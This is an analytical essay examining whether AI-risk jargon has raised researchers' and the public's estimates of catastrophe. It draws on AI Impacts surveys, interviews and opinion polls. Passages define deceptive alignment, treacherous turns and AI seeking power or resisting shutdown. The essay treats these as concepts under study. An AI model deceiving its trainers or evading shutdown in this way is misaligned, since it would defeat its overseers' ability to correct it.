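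Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the first argument, 30 had not, so they didn't need to know even the field's name to find its central argument convincing. Researchers who had heard of alignment accepted the argument slightly more often (roughly 63% compared with 53%), but with so few people, chance could easily produce that gap. Across several such comparisons, Gates concludes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that people who have already heard of AI safety or alignment are "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to be sympathetic to the arguments. Field found something similar, and selection could explain Gates's result just as well.

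The interviews also count against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments. Forty researchers responded to the first argument without calling it valid, although Gates had just explained it to them. The common objections in *Interviews* are about how people will build AI. Some researchers expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to test systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Others thought that designers wouldn't choose an objective that gave an AI a reason to resist being switched off, or that humans and other AIs would stop it. These researchers might be wrong, but teaching them the term "instrumental convergence" wouldn't answer their objections.

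Some people may also know the terms and accept the arguments because of their research field, rather than because one led to the other. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates found that researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by pursuing rewards, tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments and were more likely to have heard of AI alignment. Their work may expose them to the term more often, and watching a program earn its reward in a way nobody intended may make the argument easier to believe. Gates warns that the comparisons between fields were chaotic and that most can't be trusted.

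Someone can accept an argument as valid without expecting a catastrophe. Thirty of the 97 interviewees (31%) said at some point that humanity would never build the kind of general AI Gates was asking about, although nine of those 30 also said at some point that it would.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates thinks the effects may have been more common among people new to AI safety, though this was hard to tell. This pattern was clearer in the audience at the Harvard event. But Gates didn't ask in which direction the researchers' beliefs had changed. Those who had never called the first argument valid were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had, so some of them may have come away with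 a better reason not to worry.

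## Have researchers' estimates risen as the terms spread?

Gates contacted the same researchers twice, about half a year apart. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers nearly the same questions over a longer period, from 2016 to 2024, during which writers coined several of the disputed terms. If the terms inflate people's belief in catastrophe, estimates should rise once people start using them. The median answer to the main question about extinction was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, then 10% in 2024. But few machine learning researchers know the terms well, and surveys of the people who use them every day differ from one to the next in their questions or samples.

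### When writers coined the terms

"Foom" dates from late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues coined "deceptive alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A deceptively aligned AI behaves as its developers want during training because it has worked out that they would otherwise change its goals.

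Soares introduced "sharp left turn" in an essay published in June 2022. "Gradual disempowerment" comes from the title of a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that even if no AI seizes power, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, as AI takes over the work that made people necessary to those institutions.

"P(doom)" has no such clear starting point. It was an in-joke among people who worried about AI until journalists picked it up in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

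| Term | Date | Last AI Impacts survey before it | First one after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | Late 2008 | None | 2016 |
| Treacherous turn | 2014 | None | 2016 |
| Deceptive alignment | 2019 | 2016 | 2022 |
| Sharp left turn | June 2022 | 2016 | 2023 |
| P(doom), in the news | 2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Gradual disempowerment | January 2025 | 2024 | None yet |

AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey in the same summer as Soares's essay, too early for the phrase to have reached many respondents.

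A term can't affect anyone before somebody coins it, but its effect could come years later. Yearly counts of each term in forum posts, papers and newspapers would measure exposure much better than these dates do.

The ideas are also older than the names. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, so people could believe in something like foom long before 2008. "Deceptive alignment" overlaps heavily with the earlier term "treacherous turn", but Hubinger and colleagues also explained how ordinary training might produce a deceptively aligned AI. A reader who became more worried after their paper could have been responding to this explanation rather than the new name.

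### Four surveys of machine learning researchers

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts contacted people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those in both earlier surveys.

The risk columns in this table are for the general question AI Impacts introduced in 2022, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances". The last column gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50%.

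| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk | Mean risk | Machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Not asked | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 17% | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

An older question extends the series back to 2016. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%.

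In 2023 the mean answer to this question was 9%, much lower than the 16.2% for the general question about extinction. This question assumes that machines can do everything better than people, which should, if anything, make an AI catastrophe more likely. The researchers may have given lower answers because they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

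The median doubled, but it can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. In 2023, at least 41% of respondents answered 10% or more on each of the three extinction questions, so that share needed to rise by no more than nine percentage points for the median to reach 10%.

The mean rose by 2.1 points. Portfolio doesn't report how many people answered the general question in 2024, but 1,489 answered one of the three versions. If half of them got the general version, as in 2023, and their answers varied about as much as they did then, the rise is roughly two standard errors. A change that large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

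The results are similar when all three versions are combined. The mean was 18.2% in 2024 and 16.6% in 2023, with each 2023 version weighted by the number of people who answered it. The researchers in the sample probably gave slightly higher estimates in 2024.

Concern about some risks fell slightly. The share of researchers who thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share for manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Support for giving more priority to AI safety research barely changed, rising from 70% to 72%. The share who would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

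### Did worried researchers become more likely to answer?

Most researchers AI Impacts contacts don't answer its surveys. If those who worry about AI are more likely to answer, the average will overstate how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its questions about extinction, and describes critics who think speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. A researcher who shares these objections has a reason not to answer, and would probably have given a low estimate.

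Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. In that analysis, response rates fell as invitation lists grew, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically got about 10%. A survey of life scientists got 15.7%. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, and concedes that the terse write-up of the 2022 survey may be partly to blame.

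The comparison with other surveys shows that AI Impacts didn't do an unusually bad job of recruiting people, but the 15% who answered may still think differently from the 85% who didn't. If the average estimate among those who didn't answer were 8%, for example, the average for everyone contacted would be about 9% instead of 16%.

If worried people were overrepresented to the same degree in every survey, the estimates would be too high, but the trend would still be accurate. However, the response rate has fallen with every survey, so the bias may have changed and distorted the trend.

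Suppose AI Impacts contacts 1,000 people and 150 answer, of whom 66 (44%) put the risk at 10% or more. A year later, 15 of those 66 and 35 of the other 84 don't answer. Of the 100 who still do, 51 put the risk at 10% or more. The median has risen from 5% to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. The response rates match those of 2023 and 2024, but the other figures are invented.

For this to happen, less worried people would have to drop out almost twice as often as worried ones. There is no direct evidence that they did. Concern about false information and manipulation fell slightly, which is weak evidence against it, because a sample with more worried people might also worry more about those. But people who fear extinction don't necessarily fear deepfakes more than their colleagues do.

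The sample can also change in other ways. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. If these researchers tend to be more worried or less worried than academics, losing them from the sample would shift the average even if everyone invited responded.

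### A question about the foom scenario

Extinction could happen in many ways, so even a large change in belief about one named scenario might hardly affect the total estimate. AI Impacts has also repeatedly asked researchers about something close to foom, without using the word. It gave them the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. It asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct.

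| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of machine intelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of it | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each survey. Grace and colleagues call the results remarkably stable. If the effect of the labels was still growing between 2016 and 2023, it should have shown up more clearly here than in the extinction questions, unless the range of 41–60% was too wide to reveal it.

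The series began eight years after the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, so it can't show whether the word "foom" changed anyone's mind when it was new. AI Impacts also describes a milder event than foom, because progress that becomes ten times faster over five years would give people time to react.

There is no comparable series for the treacherous turn. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. Grace and colleagues describe it as arguably the most sinister trait on the list, and it is a large part of the argument that AI could cause extinction. If ominous words always made things seem likelier, one would expect this trait to rank higher. This is weak evidence, though, because the traits also differ in what they describe.

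### Newer surveys with different questions

Researchers and journalists have published several more surveys since 2025, and some contain alarming numbers. None extends the AI Impacts series, because each used a different question, different respondents or both.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from various countries rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if AI developers and governments carry on as usual. These estimates are higher than a median of 5% or 10% for extinction at any time, but a catastrophe here could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a few bad cyberattacks could cost that much without endangering humanity.

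In the late spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", although it finds the odds worryingly high. The Institute used the same 10% threshold in its 2022 tournament, so this survey comes closer to repeating an old question than most new ones do. The participants were different, though, and the tournament had shown that superforecasters and AI experts give very different answers. The average could therefore change just because the panel had a different mix of the two.

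The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives some of the forecasters' reasons. Those who expected early government restrictions on AI research cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action. Both sides were arguing about an event, as one would expect if news affected them more than vocabulary did, though people don't always know what has influenced them.

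In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The survey seems to be one by the online publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results in more detail.

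Cybernews asked researchers about AI that improves itself with little human help, as in "foom", though not necessarily as fast. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% said it was not at all plausible.

These results can't show whether belief in foom has grown. AI Impacts asked for the probability that an argument is correct, while Cybernews asked how plausible a danger is, and people may call something plausible whether they think its probability is 5% or 60%. With 103 respondents, each percentage could also be off by about nine points by chance. And 26% of them thought AI could already improve itself in this way, so for them the question was partly about the present.

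The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts, also in November 2026. The survey asked whether advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Other respondents thought the risk was low, and some refused to give an estimate because too little is known.

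In such a small group, three colleagues at one university can noticeably raise the average, and so can leaving out people who refuse to answer. If 20 people say 5%, three say 70% and the rest decline, the mean is about 13%, compared with 5% without the three.

The Harvard audience shows that who is surveyed can affect the average estimate much more than anything that happened between surveys. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the general one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Before the talk, the audience's mean was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference mainly to who came, but they had also changed the wording and the answer format, and more than two years had passed.

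### The people who use the terms every day

Researchers who work on AI risk would be a much better group in which to look for an effect of the terms, because they encounter the terms constantly. Several surveys of these researchers have found much higher estimates than those of machine learning researchers in general. That difference could come from selection, as with Field's experts. A rise in the group's own estimates would be better evidence of an effect.

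The earliest figure comes from an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, a few months before the foom debate. Participants gave a median probability of 5% that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is surprisingly low by later standards, given that they cared enough about catastrophes to attend a conference on them.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed 44 people who researched the long-term risks of AI at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%.

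At about the same time, another team surveyed 75 researchers from several of the same organisations and some others. They asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was, including one caused by people misusing it. That question covers more possibilities than Bensinger's, so the answers should have been higher. The median was 10% and the mean was 23%.

| Survey | People | Outcome | Median | Mean |
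|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI did not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| The other team | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| The other team | 75 | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Bensinger and one of the other survey's organisers discussed the gap online. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey, and MIRI's staff were exceptionally pessimistic, with a mean of 80%. Without those five, Bensinger's overall mean falls from 40% to about 35%. If you also remove everyone who didn't name an employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, it falls to 28%, not far above the other survey's 23%.

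The answer format may explain some of the rest. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other team gave them a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger pointed out that such a list makes low answers look normal. AI Impacts, too, got lower answers from people who chose among buttons. Bensinger also thought some of his respondents might have followed an online discussion that led to the survey, or known that he considered the risk high.

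Using the 75-person survey as the "before" and Bensinger's as the "after" would make it look as if the median had tripled. Differences this large between surveys would hide an effect of a few points from the terms themselves.

The last row of the table comes from a February 2026 survey, taken before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. Whether belief has risen in this community depends on which earlier survey you choose. The median is five points lower than in Bensinger's survey and 20 points higher than in the other team's question about the next 50 years, which has the most similar deadline. Each earlier survey also used a different definition and asked different people. Summit organisers invite people who have made a career of existential risk, so anyone who stopped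 believing in the risk and left the field would not be there.

Two long-running community surveys don't show whether estimates of AI risk have risen. The LessWrong census has repeatedly asked how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, but that includes catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Effective Altruism Survey covers a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available, and many of its members work on AI risk. The survey's regular questions are about how much priority each cause deserves. A person may give AI a higher priority because the field has more useful jobs than it used to, without thinking that catastrophe has become more likely.

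Individual estimates are no easier to compare over time. When Bensinger published his results, a reader compared them with about 15 earlier estimates and found they were roughly the fourth highest, although many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. Readers suggested that researchers might state lower probabilities in public to avoid seeming strange. One reader said he felt uneasy giving 65% for outcomes to which he expected respected colleagues to give only 10%, even in a survey he believed was anonymous.

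The spread of the terms could also raise the estimates people report without changing their beliefs. If "what's your p(doom)?" becomes an ordinary question, people who have privately believed 65% for years may feel freer to say so. This objection applies less to the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents don't have to defend their answers in front of colleagues.

### What moved after each new term

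Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Hubinger and colleagues coined "deceptive alignment", and the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. In the 14 months between the 2022 survey and the next one, in October 2023, researchers had their first real chance to come across "sharp left turn", p(doom) appeared in the news, and two widely signed letters warned about AI. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Machine learning researchers brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years, so the surveys can detect a change of mind. But the median estimate for extinction did not change on either of the questions that AI Impacts repeated.

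A year like that should have raised the estimates if either the names or the arguments had a strong effect on these researchers. Better AI systems may have pushed estimates up while something else, such as governments' new interest in regulation, pushed them down. Adding four venues to the survey is a less likely explanation, since Grace and colleagues found it had no notable effect on opinion.

The finding that estimates stayed the same is also imprecise, because only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022. The mean rose by 0.5 points from 2022 to 2023, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4.

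The clearest increase came between 2023 and December 2024, when none of the listed terms was new. "Gradual disempowerment" appeared a month after the survey, so it can't have contributed. The older terms might have reached more researchers during that period, and p(doom) remained in the news. But AI systems also improved, and researchers brought their forecast for machine intelligence forward by another five years. AI progress doesn't easily explain the increase either, because researchers had brought the forecast forward by 13 years between the previous two surveys and their risk estimates had hardly changed. A delayed reaction to AI progress would be consistent with both results, and so would chance.

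With two successive surveys the size of the 2023 one, AI Impacts would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.5 points in the mean. Suppose a fifth of the respondents learned a term between the two surveys, roughly the share of Field's experts who knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well. The term would have to raise their estimates by 12.5 points to move the overall mean by 2.5. If it raised their estimates by one point, the overall mean would rise by 0.2 points, and AI Impacts would need to survey more than 200,000 people each time to detect the change. A flat median in this group therefore rules out a very large label effect on people who learned the terms, but little else.

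The next AI Impacts survey will be the first since the term "gradual disempowerment" appeared, and its results may be harder to interpret than earlier ones. Since 2022, the survey's extinction questions have included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." A researcher who knew only the older scenarios might have taken this to mean an AI seizing power. One who has read Kulveit and colleagues might also count a slow loss of human influence to AI without any conflict. The second researcher could therefore give a higher number than the first even if both expect the same future.

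## Has public fear followed the vocabulary or events?

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity far more often than AI Impacts has surveyed researchers. In April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity. That fell to 36% by the end of 2024, more than a year after p(doom) first appeared in the news, and was back up to 45% by April 2026. Polls in September 2026, after several alarming events, produced higher numbers, but most used different questions.

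### One question over three years

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare because most surveys happen only once. The closest thing to a series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the question was repeated that November. Later results come from MarketingProfs for 2024, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

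| Date | People | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls like it is about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2). The fall from 46% to 36% and the later rise to 45% are both too large to plausibly be chance, but the difference between 43% and 45% could be.

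The questions that came before this one also changed. It was the last of three questions on 3 April 2023, but it is number 30 in the published results for 2026, after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether to trust AI with decisions about deadly force. A change of order made no difference between the two polls in April 2023, but it could in other polls.

The fall counts against the idea that p(doom) made the public more fearful, since it came after journalists had picked up the term. It counts equally against the idea that people become more afraid as AI becomes more capable, because AI systems improved throughout 2023 and 2024. One possible explanation is that the April 2023 figure was unusually high because the open letter calling for a pause had just come out, and people may have become less concerned as they heard less about it.

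In 2025, Americans grew more concerned about several effects of AI, including extinction. Between March and June, concern about the end of the human race rose by 6 points. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%, and the share who didn't trust it to give accurate information rose from 43% to 50%. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. Words like "foom" have nothing to do with deepfakes, so a general shift against AI fits these results better than the spread of a few terms. Kulveit and colleagues published "gradual disempowerment" that January, but few members of the public had probably come across it by June.

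The American series starts after the release of ChatGPT, so it has no earlier level for comparison, but a British one does. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking. YouGov connects the rise with ChatGPT and with a Center for AI Safety statement, signed by senior figures in the field, that compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. P(doom) appeared in the news in the same year, so we can't tell from the rise which of these mattered.

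### Why other polls don't extend the series

Yahoo and YouGov reported in October 2025 that 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The online magazine *The Argument* reported in "25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care" (2026) that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

Fear probably didn't halve between the two polls. Yahoo's 53% includes everyone who said "somewhat likely", which people may say about anything they can't rule out. The Argument's article doesn't give the exact question or the possible answers, so its 27% may leave out some people who would have said "somewhat likely" to Yahoo. "Destroy humanity" is also a broader phrase than "go extinct", because a civilisation can collapse and leave survivors. The Argument also polled only registered voters.

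Two polls from September 2026 again used different questions. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

| Date | Poll | What people said | Share |
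|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

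Read as a trend, the last column would mean that fear nearly halved by June and then more than doubled by mid-September.

A single poll can produce several headlines. In the Politico survey, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) added up the top three answers. Another writer could have counted the top two and reported that only 37% see a significant risk, or counted the top four and reported that 78% see some risk.

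Support for a pause is also hard to compare across polls. It was 57% or more in YouGov's wording test in April 2023 and 48% in the Politico survey, but YouGov asked about a smaller step, stopping some kinds of AI development for six months. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that support fell.

Another YouGov poll comes close to testing the effect of the word "AI", because its question was almost the same as the one in the main series but referred to "a technology" instead. In that poll, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI in April 2026. Since AI is a technology, concern about "a technology" should be at least as high as concern about AI. People may become more concerned when a question gives them something specific to picture, as researchers in the AI Impacts survey seemed to when a question mentioned losing control. But these were separate polls, and chance could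 also explain a 4-point gap.

### How many people know the terms?

YouGov's question contains no jargon, so people can say they fear extinction without having heard of p(doom). To compare the spread of the vocabulary with YouGov's series, we would need to know how many people had heard each term by each date. Search data and counts of news articles could help, although they would measure interest and news coverage rather than what people know. A poll that asked whether people had heard of "superintelligence" or "p(doom)" would be better, particularly if it included a made-up term to identify people who claim to know terms they don't.

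The more technical terms probably hadn't reached many people. Most of Field's AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and the public is unlikely to know it better. P(doom) has had much more press coverage, but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by Axios on 9 September 2026, still defined it for readers and described it as a shorthand that insiders use.

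The YouGov polls could fail to detect even a very large effect of vocabulary on public concern. Suppose one in ten Americans learned the term p(doom) between two polls, and the term alone made half of them newly concerned about extinction. The national figure would rise by only 5 points, slightly less than the margin of error for the difference between two polls.

People who know more about AI seem to be more worried. In the 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% of everyone. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, the figure was 63% among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37% among those who never used them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that people who scored highly on its measure of AI knowledge were more likely to see the risks as a good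 reason not to develop advanced AI.

None of these polls separated knowing the terms from knowing anything else about AI. Age may also explain part of the pattern. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 64. If younger adults also use AI more, frequent users would be more worried on average even if using AI didn't make anyone more worried.

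### September 2026

Several things that might have frightened people happened within three weeks. On 26 August, according to Fortune, OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the role of about 700 AI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Researchers at Anthropic then issued a series of public warnings, which Scribner dates to Tuesday 8 September.

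Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they can't fully control. Evan Hubinger, who helped coin "deceptive alignment" and still worked at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which would leave a little over three years instead of ten and make the estimate considerably more alarming to anyone who read only the summary.

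The warnings used little jargon. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all" and Hubinger that it "could kill all humans". The Los Angeles Times explained how this might happen without using "p(doom)", "foom" or "treacherous turn". Scribner's explanation of p(doom) came out the day after the warnings and because of them, so in this case the event spread the term. Scribner also gave readers reasons to distrust the term, saying that people define doom differently and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance at 10–20%, but the article quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

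Many polls followed, including Politico's on 13–15 September. By then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also called for AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* covers British opinion after that week's warnings.

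The last national figure from YouGov's main series before the warnings is 45%, from April, five months earlier. Opinion could have changed a lot in that time for other reasons. Gallup (2026) had already found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% the year before.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023:

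| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% | 44% |

Only interviews after 8 September could reflect the warnings, and a comparison with 2023 also includes the effects of everything else that happened in those three years. If liberals make up 30% of the public, for example, and nobody else changed their mind, the national figure would have risen by just under 6 points.

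Neither words nor events alone can easily explain the split between liberals and conservatives, because both groups could read the same news. Politicians may have influenced how people reacted to it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected it. In June 2025, before this dispute, the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that general concern about AI was almost the same in both parties (50% and 51%). By late September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. Terms such as "superintelligence" could also have affected only one side, as "global warming" did in Schuldt's experiment, but no poll has tested this.

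The size of the split also depends on the question. In the Politico survey, 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Suppose YouGov had repeated its main question in mid-September and found that 55% were concerned. The rise from 45% in April would be good evidence that people had become more afraid, but not that the term p(doom) had caused the change, because people who read about the term in September usually read about the warnings too, and often about the attack on Hugging Face.

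An extra poll between 26 August and 7 September would have helped separate the effect of the reports about the attack from that of the warnings. The reports alone may not have reached many people, since most participants in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of the incident. But even daily polls couldn't have separated the effect of Hubinger's estimate from that of the explanations of p(doom), because the two reached the public within about a day of each other.

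### Likely, but not important

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters did the first but not the second, so only about 2% did both. That is about 7% of the people who thought extinction was likely. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two, so believing that AI would probably kill everyone made almost no difference to whether people saw it as a priority. (The published percentages are rounded, so the 7% could really be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.)

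Lakshya Jain, who runs political data for The Argument, thinks the danger of AI stays theoretical for voters until AI affects their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls didn't show how much voters would punish Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If he's right, people believe what they tell pollsters but won't act on it until they are affected personally.

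They may also be thinking of the distant future. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 51% said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, but only 18% said so about the next ten. Someone who expects extinction in 800 years can, without contradiction, care more about present concerns. Others may think that no politician can do anything about it, or may have two more urgent problems.

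A simpler possibility is that people who choose "likely" don't mean more than 50%. In the same poll, 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 62% said the same about an act of God, so at least 32% must have said both. Humanity can only be wiped out once, so those respondents can't have given each cause more than an even chance unless they thought a single event could count as both.

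Concern doesn't show how likely people think an event is, either. Although 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. The word "concerned" in YouGov's main question can describe how probable people think an event is or how terrible it would be.

The answers also change when people have to choose among risks. YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war. In the Western countries YouGov surveyed, only 9–16% of people picked robots or AI.

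The Argument's 27% is therefore compatible with very different average credences. If those voters meant a 70% chance and everyone else meant 5%, the average would be about 23%. If they meant 20% and everyone else meant 1%, it would be about 6%. The number of people who say "likely" could also rise without anyone's credence rising, since a frightening week in the news could make people readier to use the word. Conversely, a name for the risk could raise everyone's estimate by two points without moving anyone from "unlikely" to "likely".

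## Why is the effect of a name hard to isolate, and what study could do it?

People usually learn a term such as "sharp left turn" while reading an argument about AI, often because they were already worried or had just seen alarming news. The argument, the worry and the news can all affect how likely they think a catastrophe is, so a study has to separate the effect of the name from these other effects. An experiment with several thousand people could measure the effect of seeing a name once. The effect of using a term for years is much harder to measure. Neither measurement could show on its own that names have made people's estimates too high.

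### What else changes when someone learns a name

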